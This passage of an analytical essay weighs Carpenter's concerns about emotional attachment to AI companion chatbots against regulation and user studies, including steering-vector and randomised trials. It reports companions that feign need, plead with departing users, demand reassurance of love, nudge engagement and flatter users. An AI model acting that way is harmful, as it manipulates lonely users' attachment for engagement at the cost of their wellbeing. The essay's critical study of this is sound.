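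Carpenter puts so much of the blame on companies that it is odd her only definite instructions are for their customers. Her arguments would also support rules for companies. If feigned need is manipulative, a regulator could forbid companies to make companions that plead with users who want to leave. A law could also require chatbot conversations to have confidentiality similar to therapy's, if people talk to chatbots as they would to therapists.

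Lawmakers have started to address some of Carpenter's concerns. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, gives users some of the accountability she wants by letting people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if a violation of the law injures them. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires similar reminders for users of any age. Reminders do little about attachment, because people like Ayrin already know they are talking to a chatbot. The California law doesn't limit what companies do with intimate conversations, although OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out of having theirs used for training since 2023. The original bill also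 required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use. That requirement came closest to addressing Carpenter's complaint about manipulation, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

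## Where others disagree, and what studies of users show

The California legislators who drafted the rule on engagement features assumed that a chatbot's design affects how heavily people use it. Carpenter similarly assumes that design affects how attached people become, and researchers have tested this in experiments lasting up to a month. The results also bear on two other disputes, over whether it matters that a chatbot can't return affection and whether knowing that it can't makes people safer. Researchers didn't design these studies to test Carpenter's claims, so the results sometimes apply to them only loosely.

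### Does it matter that a chatbot cannot return affection?

Carpenter told Hill that a chatbot "doesn't have your best interest at heart". This is a better argument than the fact that it has no feelings. A friend who cares about someone will sometimes tell her things she doesn't want to hear, or notice that she has stopped going out. A chatbot may produce the same words, but it has no stake in how her life goes. The company behind it can also change its personality or raise the price.

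Marianne Brandon, the sex therapist who compared these relationships to her bond with her cat, accepts that they aren't reciprocal but thinks the neurotransmitters they release are "really the only thing that matters". She has suggested chatbots to patients with fetishes they can't explore with a partner. Hill also interviewed Scott, a 44-year-old from Cleveland, who credited a Replika chatbot named Sarina with saving his marriage by helping him cope with his wife's postpartum depression.

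Taken literally, Brandon's argument would also mean that someone can have a relationship with a slot machine. She doesn't fully follow it herself. She advises against relationships with AI for adolescents, who she says can't yet look at the experience logically, so the user's judgement matters to her as well as the feeling.

Sara Megan Kay makes a stronger case from her own life. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, she describes spending years trying to get what she needed from people before she found Replika in 2021. She now has an AI husband, Jack. She says people who choose AI for companionship mostly know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Without Jack, someone in her position might have nobody. She also denies that he only flatters her, saying he "isn't afraid to tell me no". She may have been lucky or skilful in avoiding flattery, because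 the head of Nomi.AI, a rival companion app, told Axios that sycophancy is the industry's hardest problem.

Experiments support Brandon and Kay on short-term comfort. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did. The technology site Silicon Canals reports that much of the effect came from feeling heard, which a user can feel even when nobody is listening. But the longest of the studies ran for a week, so they show only short-term reductions.

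Other experiments give some reason to doubt Brandon's view. Silicon Canals describes nine studies, with 6,282 participants in total, in which people rated identical replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. This suggests that reciprocity is part of what people want.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how much they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. The warmest expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and acted as if they were invested in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers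 set the level with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed personal matters were very slightly worse off emotionally than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

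Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show whether Kay would be better off without Jack. It does suggest that simulated affection adds little lasting benefit, which supports Carpenter's view that a chatbot's sympathy is a poor replacement for someone who cares. But even if chatbots can't offer genuine care, as she says, their comfort may still help, and the loneliness experiments suggest that it does for an evening, or perhaps a week. None of these studies covers a bond that has lasted for years, as Kay's has.

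### Does knowing that a chatbot is not a friend protect people?

After telling Hill why people get attached, Carpenter said that there "needs to be an awareness" that the chatbot is not a friend. It is reasonable to hope that this awareness would help, since someone who remembers she is talking to software might discount its praise, hold back her secrets and make more effort with her human friends. Ayrin is a counterexample, since she called Leo an algorithm and still cried when a version of him ended, but she is only one person.

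Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues found the same combination in a larger group in *Digital Companionship* (2026), the final version of a study that appeared in 2025 as *She's Like a Person but Better*. They surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users and conducted 30 interviews. Everyone in the survey had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord. The average age was 32 for the ChatGPT users and 39 for the Replika users.

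Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for this mix of deep attachment and disbelief in the chatbot's sentience. Users of both products liked that the companion, unlike a person, was always available and never ran out of patience. Telling these users that the chatbot isn't human is unlikely to put them off, because they already know, and it is partly why they like it.

This shows that awareness doesn't always prevent attachment, but not that it never helps. The researchers recruited only heavy users, so they may have missed people whom awareness protected, such as someone who tried Replika for a week, decided it was just software and deleted it.

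Experiments with labels suggest that knowing a partner is an AI does reduce closeness a little. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online studies in which people felt closest to an AI when they didn't know it was one. According to Silicon Canals, the 492 participants were students who spent 15 minutes on increasingly personal questions and received replies that either people or a language model had written in advance. On the more personal questions, the AI's replies created more closeness than the human ones if the students thought a human had written them. Telling the students that the replies came from an AI reduced the closeness but did not remove it. These studies are about first impressions, since 15 minutes is not much longer than the ten minutes with a toy dinosaur that Carpenter considered too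 short for a strong bond.

Users who start with the awareness that Carpenter recommends may also lose a little of it over time. Kirk and colleagues asked people where their AI fell on a scale from tool to friend. On average they placed it nearer to tool, but those with a warm version placed it about 14 points closer to friend than those with a cold one. This gap had appeared by the end of the first week. After a month, the warm versions had also raised people's belief that AI systems in general are conscious by about 5 points out of 100, although most still thought they weren't. A single conversation had no such effect.

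Her warning also concerns motive, since a chatbot that doesn't act in the user's interests may be serving a company's. Knowing this doesn't necessarily prevent attachment either. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) quotes a user who said that unprompted messages from a companion may partly be the platform "trying to nudge me into chatting", but who after a while began to imagine how time passed for the companion, who seemed to live almost entirely in their conversations. Ayrin, who told Hill "I'm an oversharer," knew that OpenAI could study her chats and wasn't worried.

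Kay is probably right that most users know what a chatbot is, but it is harder for them to know how they will feel about one in six months. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, want companies to warn new users that the product may reduce their preference for human support, and to notify them when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. This would at least tell people something they don't already know, though Shi and colleagues present no evidence that the warnings work.

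The evidence weakens Carpenter's call for awareness as a defence against attachment. It fits better with her claim that social cues work even on people who know they are talking to a machine. None of these studies tests whether awareness protects people from bad advice. Awareness may be most useful there, since a person can be fond of a chatbot and still check what it says about a medicine.

### Does design cause dependence, or do lonely people seek chatbots out?

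Carpenter puts much of the blame for attachment on design. The rival explanation is that people are lonely first and become attached as a result. Suppose a man installs a companion app after a divorce, and a researcher surveys him a month later. His answers would show heavy use and low spirits whether the app had made him unhappy or he had been unhappy already.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) covers 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their chats. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who used them that way reported lower well-being. According to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, heavy use was not a bad sign in itself, because much depended on users' motives and circumstances. Fewer than 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, yet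 more than half described theirs as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

Silicon Canals reports on a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, published in Technology in Society in 2026. People with larger social networks were more attached to their chatbots, which the researchers had not expected. Perceived emotional support was the strongest predictor of attachment, and attachment was strongly associated with signs of dependence. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. People with few friends may be the most likely to seek out a companion, while sociable people may grow fond of a chatbot they use for other things. But each survey questioned people only once, so neither can show cause and effect.

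The survey also counted some weak signs of attachment. osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that 60 per cent of respondents used polite language with chatbots and 35 per cent missed them after time away. Of the two, only missing a chatbot is fairly close to attachment. Another survey asked people in the United States and Britain directly whether they felt an emotional bond with an AI system. Axios reports that under 10 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 said they did, and no other age group had a higher share.

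Following people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for companionship, and that use seemed to make them lonelier later. But something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

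Experiments can rule this out by assigning people at random. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the trial, later reported that among people assigned personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6 per cent. With open-ended conversations, the fall was 5.4 per cent and the rise was 9.5 per cent, while with non-personal conversations there was almost no change.

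Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is reasonable evidence that what people talk about with a chatbot can change where they want to turn for support. It is weaker evidence about what they do, since people reported these preferences themselves and may not act on them. The trial measured socialising separately, and *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that ChatGPT use went with less contact with other people and more dependence on the chatbot, especially among those who chatted longest. But the trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, and its findings on heavy use are only correlational, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The findings on heavy use in OpenAI's parallel analysis of ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), are also only correlational. Very heavy users reported more dependence, and a small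 number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals.

Shi and colleagues argue that people usually get emotional support from chatbots without seeking it. For example, a worker might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is for, and get a sympathetic answer. Surveys of chatbot use are consistent with this. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that 10 per cent of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship.

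The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best test of Carpenter's claim about design, because they changed the chatbot's behaviour directly. Each week, they asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those who used warm versions scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who used cold ones. They also scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood and nearly 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats. People also rated the warm versions as more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

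Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want a thing more while liking it less. They found that pattern in 23 per cent of participants. Some people would show it by chance, since ratings go up and down, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, about one extra person developed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal, there was about one extra person for every 11. The pattern is an early warning sign, well short of addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots concluded that the research had not yet shown either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

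Carpenter is right that design matters, although the average effects over a month were modest. There is less support for her explanation that it works by the AI learning what each user likes. Giving the model access to a person's earlier chats made almost no difference to how much people liked it and had mostly null effects overall, even though they clearly noticed that it remembered them. People also found warm versions without any memory more personalised than cold ones. For most people, then, friendliness may matter more than being known, at least in the first month. This also casts some doubt on the reasoning of Shi and colleagues, who want regulators to limit chatbots' memory of emotional conversations because they think it speeds up attachment.

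The trial is also relevant to Grok's Ani, which was instructed to be crazily in love. People became most attached to a moderately warm version; they liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it. Most people might find Ani off-putting, and those who keep using it presumably enjoy that intensity. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 AI models, the typical 2025 model was closer to the moderate setting than to the warmest. An ordinary friendly assistant may therefore attach more people than a character that demands adoration, because it puts fewer people off.

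Only interviews support Carpenter's point about simulated need. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt responsible for companions that kept expressing needs, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. These accounts make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is. The experiments also can't show what companies intend, and they provide little evidence about extreme use. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to their AI for at most 50 minutes a week, while Ayrin once spent 56 hours.
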